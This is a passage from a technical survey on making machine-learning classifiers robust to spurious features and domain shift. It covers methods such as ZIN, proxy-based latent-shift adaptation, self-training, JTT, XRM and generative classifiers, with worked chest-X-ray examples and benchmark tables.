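Crome relies mainly on neutral pairs to defend against entangled features, and the ablations support their use. Srivastava and colleagues tried four versions, and each beat training on upgraded and degraded pairs alone. The version using unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. The best version on reWordBench rewrote the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style. Crome's performance also depends on the quality of the rubrics and rewrites. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B produced them, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6, and it fell behind RRM on hard chat, with 68.8% against 72.0%.

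A quality missing from the rubrics gets no upgraded or degraded pairs of its own, so the reward model has to learn it mainly from the original comparisons. If the quality does not depend on the question, neutral pairs may teach the model to ignore it. Courtesy and clear prose are welcome in almost any answer, but a tie label on two answers paired with an unrelated question treats them as spurious. This may be one reason Crome gained so little on chat.

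## Using proxies and unlabelled data from the new domain

Hospital records contain variables that have little to do with what a scan shows, such as its date or the patient's ward. One such variable can serve as a proxy for many unlisted features if they all change with it or share a cause with it. For example, hospitals often scan seriously ill patients in bed with a portable machine, and these scans show more tubes and lines. A developer who can estimate how many patients are seriously ill can account for all these features without listing them.

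### Splitting the data by time or place

Because inputs and labels alone cannot identify the core features, Lin and colleagues designed ZIN to use an auxiliary variable z, such as time or location, which divides the training data into K artificial domains. A function ρ assigns each example to these domains, wholly or in part, from z alone. ZIN solves

min over Φ, w and max over ρ, w₁, …, w_K of R(w ∘ Φ) + λ Σₖ [Rₖ(w ∘ Φ) − Rₖ(wₖ ∘ Φ)].

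Φ is the representation, w is a classifier shared by all domains, and wₖ is a classifier for domain k alone. R is the average loss, and Rₖ is domain k's part of it. Each bracket measures how much using wₖ instead of w would reduce the loss on domain k. This reduction is zero if the features in Φ relate to the label in the same way in every domain. Because ρ maximises the penalty, it splits the data in the way that makes spurious features look most unstable, so Φ has to exclude them to keep the penalty low.

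In the earlier two-hospital example, the shadow is equally reliable at both hospitals, but the marker's reliability differs between them. If the hospital labels are lost but one hospital's scans are all older, ρ can recover the split from the dates. However, using both features instead of the shadow alone lowers the cross-entropy loss by 0.300 bits and adds a penalty of only 0.0123λ bits, so ZIN drops the marker only if λ exceeds about 24.

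Let H(Y | A) be the lowest loss that any classifier can reach from A. ZIN needs an auxiliary variable that meets two conditions:

- H(Y | core features, ρ(z)) = H(Y | core features) for every ρ. Once the core features are known, z adds nothing about the label.
- For every spurious feature s, some ρ makes H(Y | s) − H(Y | s, ρ(z)) larger than a fixed positive constant. Each spurious feature must change its relation to the label somewhere along z.

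Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN discards core features if the first condition fails and keeps spurious ones if the second fails. The first condition rules out variables that are direct causes or consequences of the label, such as an antibiotic prescription written after the diagnosis. Even a date can violate it, because if pneumonia is more common in winter, the same faint shadow on an X-ray is stronger evidence of pneumonia in January than in July. It also rules out assigning examples to domains one by one according to a model's errors, as EIIL does.

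In the table, IRM received a true or hand-made division into domains, while ZIN had only the auxiliary variable.

| Task | Auxiliary variable | ERM | ZIN | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data, worst accuracy | Time | 57.3% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| Smiling in CelebA, worst accuracy | Seven attributes, not including sex | 47.6% | 67.3% | 75.0% |
| House prices, worst squared error | Year of construction | 0.670 | 0.482 | 0.682 |
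| Land cover in Africa, accuracy | Latitude and longitude | 58.3% | 66.1% | Not tested |

In the CelebA task, the spurious feature was sex. ZIN was no better than ERM with one of the seven attributes, but reached 63.5% with four. In the land-cover task, the training data came from outside Africa. Accuracy was 62.5% with climate as the auxiliary variable, lower than with location, probably because climate helps determine what grows in a place and so violates the first condition. Giving the climate data to ERM as an ordinary input lowered its accuracy to 54.8%.

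The proofs cover feature selection and linear representations but not deep networks. A suitable variable may also be missing. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) notes that for graph data, such as molecules, auxiliary information is often unavailable or expensive.

### When a hidden cause becomes more common

ZIN looks for features whose relation to the label never changes. Sometimes the correct prediction for the same input does change, because an unobserved cause U of both the input and the label has become more common. *Latent shift* is the assumption that only the distribution of U differs between domains, while every relation given U stays fixed. The correct prediction in a new domain is then

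p_new(y | x) = Σᵤ p(y | x, u) p_new(u | x).

Suppose U = 1 if a patient was already seriously ill and U = 0 otherwise, and nobody recorded U. Among patients with a faint shadow, the probability of pneumonia is 0.8 if U = 1 and 0.3 if U = 0. The scan gives no information about U, so p_new(u | x) is p_new(u). In training, 10% of patients have U = 1, so the correct prediction is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35.

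The proxy is a ward note, which is positive for 90% of patients with U = 1 and 20% of those with U = 0. In a new hospital, 55% of the notes are positive. If q is the share of patients with U = 1, then 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.55, so q = 0.5. The prediction for a faint shadow rises to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

If the scan does carry information about U, the same reasoning applies to each scan separately. When a scan is three times as likely under U = 1 as under U = 0, the probability that U = 1 is 25% in training and 75% in the new hospital, so the prediction rises from 0.425 to 0.675.

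The precision of the estimate depends on how well the proxy separates the two groups. With 100 patients, the share of positive notes has a standard error of about 5 points. Dividing by 0.9 − 0.2 gives a standard error of about 7 points for q. If the note were positive for 60% of one group and 50% of the other, the standard error for q would be about 50 points, and the estimate would be useless.

The proxy must also be unrelated to the scan once U is known, so a ward that doctors chose after seeing the scan would not qualify. A new scanner breaks the latent-shift assumption because it changes how scans look for patients with the same U.

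### A bridge from the proxy to the label

The calculation used probabilities given U, which nobody can measure directly. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) avoids estimating those probabilities by using a *bridge function*, which connects the proxy directly to the label.

Two training hospitals are enough to find it in this example. Among patients with a faint shadow, the first hospital has 27% positive notes and 35% pneumonia. In the second hospital, where 30% of patients have U = 1, the figures are 41% and 45%. Both hospitals lie on the line

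pneumonia rate = 0.157 + 0.714 × share of positive notes.

At 55% positive notes, the line gives 0.55, the same answer as before, without any knowledge of U. In general, the bridge is a function m(w, x) of the proxy's value w and the input x that satisfies E_r[Y | x] = Σ_w m(w, x) P_r(w | x) in every training domain r. In the new domain, the developer keeps m and replaces P_r(w | x) with the new domain's distribution of w given x.

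If U has k possible values, this approach needs at least k training domains and a proxy with at least k values. If U is continuous, no finite number of domains is enough in general, although the error may shrink as domains are added. Every value of U in the new domain must also occur in training.

Tsai and colleagues have another version that needs only one labelled domain and allows a continuous U. In both the training domain and the new one, it requires a *concept*, an observed variable through which the input affects the label. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) describes an earlier method by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues that needs only the inputs from the new domain. However, Tsai and colleagues point out that this earlier method requires U to be discrete with a known number of values.

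In three simulated tasks with three training domains each, pooled ERM reached AUCs of 0.803, 0.894 and 0.848. The bridge raised these to 0.885, 0.932 and 0.857, and models trained on labelled data from the new domain reached 0.943, 0.943 and 0.888.

Tsai and colleagues then resampled chest X-rays from MIMIC so that "no finding" applied to 10% of women and 90% of men, which made sex a shortcut, and shifted these rates in the new domain. The proxy was the patient's age. With the radiology report as the concept, adaptation recovered much of the performance of a model trained on the new domain. But a hospital with such reports could often extract the labels from them, which is how this test got its labels. With two training domains and no reports, adaptation was no better than similar models trained only on the source data. The rates for women in those two domains were 10% and 20%, so the bridge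 had to extrapolate far from two similar domains.

### One proxy and no proxy in the new hospital

Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, need less data but assume more about the input. They start from one labelled domain with a discrete proxy, or from several domains of which only one has labels. With a proxy, the method works as follows:

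1. An encoder network estimates the probability of each hidden state from the input, and a table converts these probabilities into a prediction of the proxy. Both learn by predicting the proxy in the training data.
2. Many combinations of encoder and table fit equally well. A penalty on the most uneven row of the table selects the least extreme one.
3. A separate classifier, or expert, learns to predict the label for each hidden state. The experts share all their layers except the last, and the encoder's probabilities determine how much each one counts.
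4. In the new domain, the encoder's outputs on unlabelled inputs show how common each hidden state has become. The developer reweights the experts accordingly.

The method assumes that each hidden state has some input that reveals it with probability at least η, where η > 0.5. The error in the recovered probabilities is at most a constant times (1 − η)/(2η − 1). This ratio is 0.125 at η = 0.9 and 2 at η = 0.6. Prashant and colleagues argue that inputs with many informative features push η towards 1. The ward-note example violates the assumption because its scans carry no information about U.

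In experiments on US census data, a hidden minority grew from 5% of the training data to 95% of the test data. When the task was to predict employment and the hidden cause was disability, the proposed method was 70.9% accurate, compared with 67.0% for ERM and 68.9% for the bridge method of Tsai and colleagues. For predicting long commutes, it was 65.8% accurate, compared with 55.2% and 55.9%, but the proxy was synthetic. The bridge method was also at a disadvantage in these comparisons because it received random noise in place of whichever variable was missing, the proxy or the domain label.

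### Hidden states that look alike

Both approaches assume that the proxy can distinguish all the hidden states. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption by grouping hidden states that produce the same distribution of the proxy into a *latent equivalent class*. For example, if an inspector cannot tell good drone factories from excellent ones, both go in one class. The training domains then only need to differ in how they mix the classes. With three classes, this takes at least three domains whose mixtures are linearly independent.

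Differences within a class can still cause errors. Suppose U = 1 in the ward-note example covers two equally common illnesses, with pneumonia probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and 90% of notes are positive for each illness. If all the U = 1 patients at the new hospital have the first illness, the correct prediction is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60, but the notes are still 55% positive and the bridge still gives 0.55. Rahiminasab and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the proxy captures the differences that matter for the outcome.

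Their algorithm, PQAL, chooses which examples to send to an expert for a proxy value, favouring those whose proxy is hardest to predict. It also uses a few labels from the new domain to adjust the bridge. They tested it on five datasets, each at five strengths of shift. It had a lower error than the other methods in 22 of the 25 cases, and the three exceptions were all at the weakest shift.

The hidden causes, proxies and outcomes in these tests were synthetic. The fairest comparison for PQAL is ERM trained on a few labels from the new domain, because the other proxy methods used no labels from that domain. At the strongest shift in the simulation with a discrete proxy, the squared error was 0.222 for PQAL, 0.279 for ERM with a few labels, 0.411 for the bridge method and 0.473 for the method of Prashant and colleagues. A model with access to all the samples in the target pool had a squared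 error of 0.110.

To partly check whether the domains are diverse enough, a developer can estimate the proxy's distribution in each domain and count the independent directions in which these distributions differ substantially. If a finer proxy or more domains raise this count without improving predictions, the proxy may not capture the part of the shift that affects the outcome.

| Method | Training data | Data from the new domain | Main condition |
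|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues, with concepts | One labelled domain with proxies and concepts | Inputs, proxies and concepts | The inputs vary enough with the hidden cause |
| Tsai and colleagues, several domains | Labelled domains with proxies | Inputs and proxies | At least as many domains and proxy values as hidden states |
| Prashant and colleagues | One labelled domain with proxies, or several domains with one labelled | Inputs | Some inputs clearly reveal each hidden state |
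| Rahiminasab and colleagues | Labelled domains with proxies | Inputs, some proxies and a few labels | Outcomes do not depend on differences the proxy misses |

### Self-training on unlabelled data

A developer without a proxy may still have plenty of unlabelled scans from the new hospital. In self-training, a model labels the new examples and then trains on those labels. Entropy minimisation, a closely related method, adjusts the model to make its predictions more confident. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, prove that both methods can remove spurious features from a linear classifier, even though neither explicitly targets them.

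"Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift" analyses the loss exp(−|t|), where t is the classifier's score and its sign is the predicted class. Suppose the core features give an example a score of 3, and a spurious feature that is unrelated to the label in the new domain adds or subtracts 1 at random. The average loss is (e⁻² + e⁻⁴)/2 ≈ 0.077, but it would be e⁻³ ≈ 0.050 without the spurious feature, so training reduces that feature's weight. If the core features give a score of 0, the spurious feature lowers the loss from 1 to e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, so training increases its weight.

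Self-training needs a starting model that already classifies most examples from the new domain fairly well by their core features. In that domain, the spurious features must be independent of both the label and the core features. The theory also requires well-separated classes without isolated clusters. If the model is already extremely confident about most examples but its outputs for a few are close to 0, the confident examples have almost no influence on training, and the few uncertain ones can increase the weight on the spurious feature.

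| Task | Before self-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sex in CelebA, hair colour spurious | 81% | 88% |
| Ten coloured digits, colour matches class in 95% of training images | 82% | 91% |
| The same, colour matches in 97% | 72% | 67% |

A small increase in the training correlation turned a gain of 9 points into a loss of 5 because the starting model was worse.

Many methods try to stabilise entropy minimisation by leaving out uncertain examples, as *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) explains. Leaving them out does not help when a shortcut makes the model confident. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) found that entropy-based adaptation can lower accuracy on Waterbirds, because low entropy does not show whether the model is using the bird or the background.

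According to *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), models that adapt continuously can also collapse when the incoming data mix several shifts, arrive in small batches or have uneven classes. Uneven classes are normal in medicine. In the NIH data, for example, only 1.2% of scans show pneumonia, so a model that confidently predicts "no pneumonia" for every scan would have low entropy and 98.8% accuracy.

### Using unstable features with help from stable ones

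Self-training discards a spurious feature, but that feature may be useful in the new domain once its relation to the label there is known. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) estimates this relation without labels. Its method, Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), trains a classifier on stable features, for example with IRM, and then uses the classifier's predictions in the new domain as *pseudo-labels*, which are noisy substitutes for the true labels.

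Suppose the shadow matches the diagnosis in 75% of scans, and half of the scans show pneumonia. For a scan with a shadow, SFB draws the pseudo-label "pneumonia" with probability 0.75, and for a scan without one, with probability 0.25. The pseudo-label is then correct with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 in each class. With ε₁ and ε₀ as the accuracies for scans with and without pneumonia, the true relation between the marker and the diagnosis is

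P(pneumonia | marker) = [P(pseudo-label "pneumonia" | marker) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

If 40% of scans with the marker receive the pseudo-label "pneumonia", the formula gives these scans a (0.4 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 0.1 probability of pneumonia, so the marker is strong evidence against pneumonia in this hospital. SFB adds the log-odds from the shadow and the marker, then subtracts the log-odds of pneumonia overall, which are 0 here. If scans without the marker have a 90% chance of pneumonia, the combined classifier is right on 90% of scans, compared with 75% for the shadow alone.

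The correction assumes that shadow and marker are independent given the diagnosis. Suppose the marker appears exactly when there is a shadow. It then adds no information, and the true probability of pneumonia given the marker is 0.75. The formula gives (0.75 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 1.5, which SFB cuts to 1, so the classifier assigns pneumonia a probability of 1 without any new evidence. Weaker dependence is plausible, since the sickest patients may have both clearer shadows and more markers from portable machines.

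The stable classifier must also be better than guessing, and its probabilities must be accurate in the new domain, which is hard to achieve when disease rates differ between hospitals. A weak stable classifier also magnifies noise. In the example, dividing by 0.25 turns a one-point error in the pseudo-label rate into a four-point error.

On the coloured digits, adaptation raised SFB's accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a model trained on labelled test-domain data. On PACS, adaptation added 2.1 to 2.9 points in each of the four visual styles. SFB also improved from 74.9% to 88.6% on synthetic data that violated the independence assumption, so moderate violations may be tolerable. On Camelyon17, the lymph-node images from several hospitals, SFB did no better than other well-tuned methods.

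### Adapting to one hospital or preparing for any

An adapted model can be worse than the original in other domains. In the SFB example, the adapted classifier treats a marker as evidence against pneumonia. In a hospital where the marker matches the diagnosis in 90% of scans, this classifier would be right on only 10%, while one using the shadow alone would still be right on 75%. A developer therefore has to repeat the adaptation for each hospital, and again when a scanner or referral rule changes. The method of Prashant and colleagues trains without data from the new domain, but it also needs unlabelled inputs from there to reweight its experts.

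ZIN is the better match when a model must work immediately in hospitals that nobody can sample in advance, because it is designed to use features that hold in every domain. It loses the extra accuracy that an unstable feature could provide in a particular hospital.

Unlabelled data cannot fully confirm the assumptions behind an adaptation, but a small labelled sample from the new hospital can at least show whether the adaptation helped. With 200 scans, the standard error of each model's accuracy is at most 3.5 points, which is small enough to detect a change as large as the one from 75% to 90%. If the adapted model does worse than the original on this sample, the developer should keep the original.

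## Training with no attribute information

Some developers have only inputs and labels, without attribute labels, usable edits, a description of the core features or a proxy. They can infer groups from a model's behaviour, usually by treating its mistakes as examples on which a shortcut fails. They can also change the training so that the model relies less on shortcuts. Inferred groups have nearly matched human attribute labels on standard benchmarks, although many early results still used attribute labels for tuning. Inputs and labels alone cannot identify the core features, so each of these methods depends on an assumption about how core and spurious features differ.

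### Mistakes as evidence of a shortcut

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, build on the observation that a network often learns an easy shortcut before it learns or memorises the exceptions. Their method, JTT, works as follows:

1. Train a model by ERM and stop early, after T epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that this model misclassifies. These form the error set.
3. Build a new training set with λ copies of each example in the error set and one copy of every other example.
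4. Train a second model on the new set by ERM.

Suppose 950 of 1,000 training examples follow the shortcut and 50 conflict with it. The first model misclassifies 40 of the 50 and 10 of the 950. If each misclassified example gets a weight of λ = 20, the conflicting examples have a total weight of 40 × 20 + 10 = 810, and the others have 10 × 20 + 940 = 1,140. The conflicting examples' share of the total weight rises from 5% to 810/1,950, or about 42%.

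Real error sets are less clean. The worst group is the one on which ERM is least accurate. The table shows how common this group is in the training data and in the error set, and the last three columns give worst-group accuracy.

| | Share of training data | Share of error set | ERM | JTT | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
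| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

The error sets contained 67% to 97% of the worst group's examples. On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and GroupDRO.

Part of the gain comes from balancing the classes. Water birds make up only 23% of the Waterbirds training set, so the first model misclassifies some of them even on water, where the shortcut gives the right answer. When Liu and colleagues removed these birds from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every example in the error set with another from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups matters more than the particular examples. On CivilComments, balancing the two classes did about as well as GroupDRO.

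Updating the error set too often also lowers worst-group accuracy. Recomputing it from the second model's errors every 10 epochs gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 88.6% when recomputing it every 50 epochs.

JTT needs no attribute labels for training, but it needs them to choose T, λ and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. When the settings were chosen by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. The validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled examples were enough to reach 86.9% worst-group accuracy, but half as many gave only 76.0%.

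### Removing the need to stop at the right moment

Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which was used to infer the domains in the earlier experiments on coloured digits, also starts from a model trained in the ordinary way. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* that EIIL uses this model's predictions to split the data into two artificial domains that violate IRM's invariance condition as strongly as possible. The developer then applies IRM or GroupDRO to those domains.

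Suppose the first model predicts pneumonia from the hospital marker alone. EIIL can then put the scans where the marker predicts the label correctly in one domain and the rest in the other. Making the model more confident would lower the loss in the first domain and raise it in the second, so IRM's penalty is large. If the first model relies on the shadow instead, the same procedure makes the shadow look unstable, and the second stage discards this core feature.

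The first model's errors and predictions are useful only if it has learned the shortcut without memorising the exceptions. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier work on inferring domains reached 79% on Waterbirds when the first model stopped training at exactly the right time, and 68% without early stopping. Finding the right time requires a validation set with attribute labels. EIIL scored 78.7% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA with such labels, but 64.5% and 41.7% without them.

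Cross-risk minimisation (XRM) removes this dependence:

1. Divide the training set at random into two halves and train one of two "twin" networks on each.
2. During training, run each twin on the half that it does not learn from. If it predicts class c with probability p, replace the example's current label with c with probability (p − 1/K) · K/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes.
3. Repeat with different settings and keep the twins that end with the most changed labels.
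4. Put an example in one inferred domain if both twins predict its original label, and in the other if either twin gets it wrong.
5. Train GroupDRO, or another method that needs groups, on the combinations of class and inferred domain.

With two classes, a prediction made with 90% confidence replaces the label 80% of the time, and one made with 55% confidence replaces it 10% of the time. A twin cannot memorise examples from the other half, so its mistakes there come from what it has learned in general. Training on the changed labels leads the other twin to make the same mistakes. Longer training therefore strengthens the twins' reliance on the shortcut, so the developer does not have to stop early. The same rule assigns domains to validation examples, and these domains can replace attribute labels in tuning.

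GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy, averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, was 79.4% with XRM's domains and 81.4% with human attribute labels. JTT averaged 58.9% when its tuning used no attribute labels.

### Combinations that training never shows

Giving rare examples more weight cannot help if a group has no examples. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, tested this with photographs of a robotic arm holding coloured objects. The task was to recognise an object's shape. The training set included every shape and every colour but only some combinations, for example red cubes and blue spheres but no blue cubes. Most methods that train without attribute labels did no better than ERM on the missing combinations.

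Their own method first pretrains a network on the images without labels. They freeze this network and train a linear classifier on its features to predict the class, expecting such a simple classifier to rely mainly on the spurious attribute. Its prediction, b, then serves as a substitute for the missing attribute label. The main network h starts from the same pretrained weights and learns through the adjusted model

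p(y | x, b) ∝ exp(h_y(x) + log p̂(y | b)),

where p̂(y | b) is the estimated share of class y among training examples with prediction b. At test time, the developer drops the second term and uses h alone.

For example, if 95% of the training images that the simple classifier labels "cow" show cows and the rest show camels, the second term contributes log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 in favour of "cow". The main network gains little from repeating this evidence. For an image of a camel in a field, its output must favour "camel" by more than 2.94 to outweigh the second term. The method therefore learns from examples that follow the shortcut as well as from exceptions. It was the only method to improve consistently on ERM when combinations were missing.

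The developer also uses b, the simple classifier's prediction, in place of attribute labels when choosing settings. This helps when nobody can list the spurious cues, because a single prediction can summarise many of them at once. However, if the simple classifier also detects the core feature, the adjustment weakens the main network's training signal for that feature.

### One labelled shortcut and one unlabelled

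Ghaznavi's method, EVaLS, keeps an existing network and retrains only its last layer, as DFR does, but chooses the examples by their loss:

1. Divide a held-out labelled set into two parts.
2. In the first part, take the k examples with the highest loss and the k with the lowest loss in each class, and retrain the last layer on them.
3. In the second part, use EIIL to infer two domains and divide each by class.
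4. Repeat with different values of k and other settings, and keep the model with the highest accuracy in its worst inferred group.

High-loss examples tend to conflict with the shortcut and low-loss examples tend to follow it, so taking equal numbers from both ends may balance the groups. Ghaznavi and colleagues analyse when this is possible by assuming that the network's scores for the minority and majority within a class follow normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. If the minority's scores vary more, some pair of tails always gives a balanced set. If they vary less, the minority's share ε must satisfy, among other conditions,

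ε ≥ 1/(1 + e^q), with q = (μ₂ − μ₁)² / (2(σ₂² − σ₁²)) + log(σ₂/σ₁).

With σ₁ = 0.8, σ₂ = 1 and a minority of 5%, the two means must be at least 1.4 apart. A network that barely uses the shortcut might not separate the groups this well, but it would also need the correction less.

One set of experiments tested DFR with a partial list of spurious features, using images that combine a photograph with a coloured picture of either a digit or an item of clothing. The photograph determines the label. The kind of picture matches the label in 75% of training examples, and its colour matches in a proportion that varies across the experiments. DFR had labels for the kind of picture but not for its colour. When colour matched in 95% of examples, DFR's worst-group accuracy over both attributes was 34.55% lower than when it had labels for both.

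EVaLS, which used neither set of labels, did better than DFR with the partial labels. It also beat a version of itself that selected its final model using the labels for the kind of picture. Selecting with those labels favoured models that were robust to the labelled shortcut, whether or not they still relied on colour.

On UrbanCars, where the background and the accompanying object are both shortcuts, EVaLS had a worst-group accuracy of 82.1%, compared with 18.7% for ERM, 73.1% for GroupDRO and 79.6% for DFR. On Waterbirds and CelebA, each with one labelled shortcut, DFR scored 3 to 5 points higher than EVaLS. EVaLS does not suit datasets such as CivilComments, where the minority group's share of the minority class differed by only 0.8 points between the domains that EIIL inferred, too little for selecting a model. The average difference on benchmarks with strong spurious correlations was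 28.7 points.

### Using more than right and wrong answers

A model can be wrong because a shortcut misled it or because it has seen too little similar data. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, estimate how uncertain the model is about each example. For each of K classes, the network outputs an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0, and the uncertainty is

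u = K / Σₖ (e_k + 1).

With two classes and no evidence for either, u is 1. With 8 units of evidence for one class and none for the other, u is 2/10 = 0.2. The method then retrains the last layer on held-out data, drawing equally from each class. It gives correctly classified examples weight 1 and misclassified ones weight u.

Ye and colleagues describe this as giving errors more weight in proportion to uncertainty, but u can never exceed 1, so under their formula no error counts for more than a correct answer, and confident errors count least. JTT does the opposite, so class balancing and the limit on how far the weights may move probably account for much of the improvement. Class balancing helped in Ye and colleagues' own ablation on CelebA.

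The method chooses its settings by worst-class accuracy, which requires no attribute labels. Its worst-group accuracy was 92.2% on Waterbirds, 84.4% on CelebA, 74.5% on MultiNLI and 80.2% on CivilComments. On CheXpert chest X-rays, with groups defined by race, sex and whether the scan had a finding, it raised worst-group accuracy from 22.0% to 73.6%, while average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.9%.

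The Waterbirds result relies on some hidden group information. The method retrains on half of the validation set, in which the dataset's creators balanced the groups, so the background no longer predicts the class. A developer who sets aside part of the original training data would not have this advantage.

In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) keep the inferred groups as part of the model. They train a network, then divide each class into an "easy" branch for the examples the network classified correctly and a "hard" branch for the rest. The network learns to predict the branch as well as the class, with a separate output for each branch. The procedure can repeat. For a new image, the output with the highest score gives both the class and the branch.

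Let ρ be the share of examples that follow the shortcut and 1 − ε the share of the first model's predictions that agree with it. If the agreement rate is the same in every group, the share of the errors that conflict with the shortcut is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

At ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this is 72%, compared with 5% of the whole dataset. In the experiments, the hard branches captured 82.2% of land birds on water, 74.4% of water birds on land and 73.3% of blond men. They captured only 47.3% of benign skin lesions without the coloured patches that often accompany benign lesions in that dataset.

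Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, with no attribute labels used for training or tuning. Finding the groups did not always improve accuracy much. On a digit task where the rare group was eights, the hard branch captured 71.4% of them, but worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, below ERM's 93.9%.

### Learning to model the whole input

An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of a label given an input. Once a shortcut explains most labels, the loss on those examples is close to zero, so they provide little training signal for learning other features. A generative classifier instead learns p(x | y), the probability of the whole input given its label, and predicts the label with the largest p(x | y)p(y). To do this well on photos of waterbirds, for example, it must model the bird as well as the water in the background.

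Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, classify images with a diffusion model. They add random noise to an image, have the model predict the noise given each class in turn, and choose the class with the smallest average error. For text, they put a class marker before a comment and choose the marker that makes the comment most probable.

All the methods were tuned without knowledge of the shift and every network was trained from scratch, so the figures for ERM and JTT are lower than those for pretrained networks.

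| | Measure | ERM | JTT | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 50.5% | 42.1% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 78.3% | 65.8% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | Worst region, later years | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | Worst group | 53.3% | 55.6% | 61.4% |

The result on Camelyon17's lymph-node images is the most relevant to a developer who cannot list the spurious features, because the fourth hospital may differ from the three training hospitals in many ways at once. The gain on CivilComments came with a large drop in accuracy on ordinary test data, from 90.6% to 79.8%.

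The image generator had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million in the smallest ordinary network, but larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds. During training on comments, the ordinary model's gradients on the majority group soon vanished, while the generative model's gradients stayed about the same size for both groups, which supports the proposed mechanism.

Li and colleagues used a simple simulation to compare linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that fits a bell curve to each class, with logistic regression. The core feature averaged +1 or −1 depending on the class, with standard deviation σ, and the spurious feature agreed with the class 90% of the time. The generative method did better than logistic regression at σ = 0.15 and worse at σ = 0.6.

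We can see why by computing the weights for a spurious feature coded as +1 or −1, with unlimited data. The generative method's weight on the spurious feature is 2.22σ² times its weight on the core feature. This ratio is 0.05 at σ = 0.15 but 0.80 at σ = 0.6, where logistic regression's is 0.40. The generative method fits a bell curve to a feature that has only two values, which here makes it overestimate how strong the feature is as evidence. At σ = 0.15, logistic regression would also rely little on the spurious feature if it had enough data, so the generative method's advantage there comes from learning with few examples.

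Generative classification is also slow, because the model has to process the image several times for each class. Li and colleagues consider it impractically slow at present, especially with diffusion models.

### Raising the learning rate or removing examples

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that networks trained in the ordinary way rely less on shortcuts when the learning rate is higher. Early in training, the network follows the shortcut. A high learning rate makes its output scores grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident, even on examples where the shortcut is wrong. These confident errors have a very high loss, so they start to dominate the updates.

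Suppose 95 of 100 examples follow the shortcut, and the network favours the shortcut's answer by a score difference of k. The loss is log(1 + e^(−k)) when the shortcut is right and log(1 + e^k) when it is wrong. The five exceptions account for 18% of the total loss at k = 1 and 97.5% at k = 5. By increasing k, a large learning rate therefore works like JTT's extra weight on the exceptions, but without a separate error set.

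Across several kinds of network, accuracy on data without the spurious correlation rose with the learning rate, up to the point where training became unstable. This accuracy also correlated strongly with the largest share of the loss that exceptions to the spurious correlation reached during training. On ordinary photographs without planted shortcuts, higher learning rates made networks rely less on the background. Trying the highest stable learning rate adds little work, since most developers tune it anyway. However, the study assumes that the core feature predicts the training labels perfectly. If some labels are wrong, confident errors on those examples would also dominate the updates.

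A developer can remove the examples from which a network learns the shortcut, instead of adding weight to exceptions. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) found that networks learn a spurious correlation mainly from a small share of the examples containing the spurious feature. The core features in these examples are hard to learn, as when a cow is barely visible in tall grass. Removing a small set of hard examples weakened the shortcut, even where the spurious signal was too weak to detect beforehand.

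Pruning and JTT treat hard examples in opposite ways. In the earlier example with 1,000 images, removing all 50 errors would raise the share that follows the shortcut from 95% to 98.9% and leave only 10 exceptions. Pruning makes more sense when few examples contain the spurious feature and the hard examples are mostly unclear images. Without attribute labels, the developer does not know which situation applies.

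### Averaging models with different shortcuts

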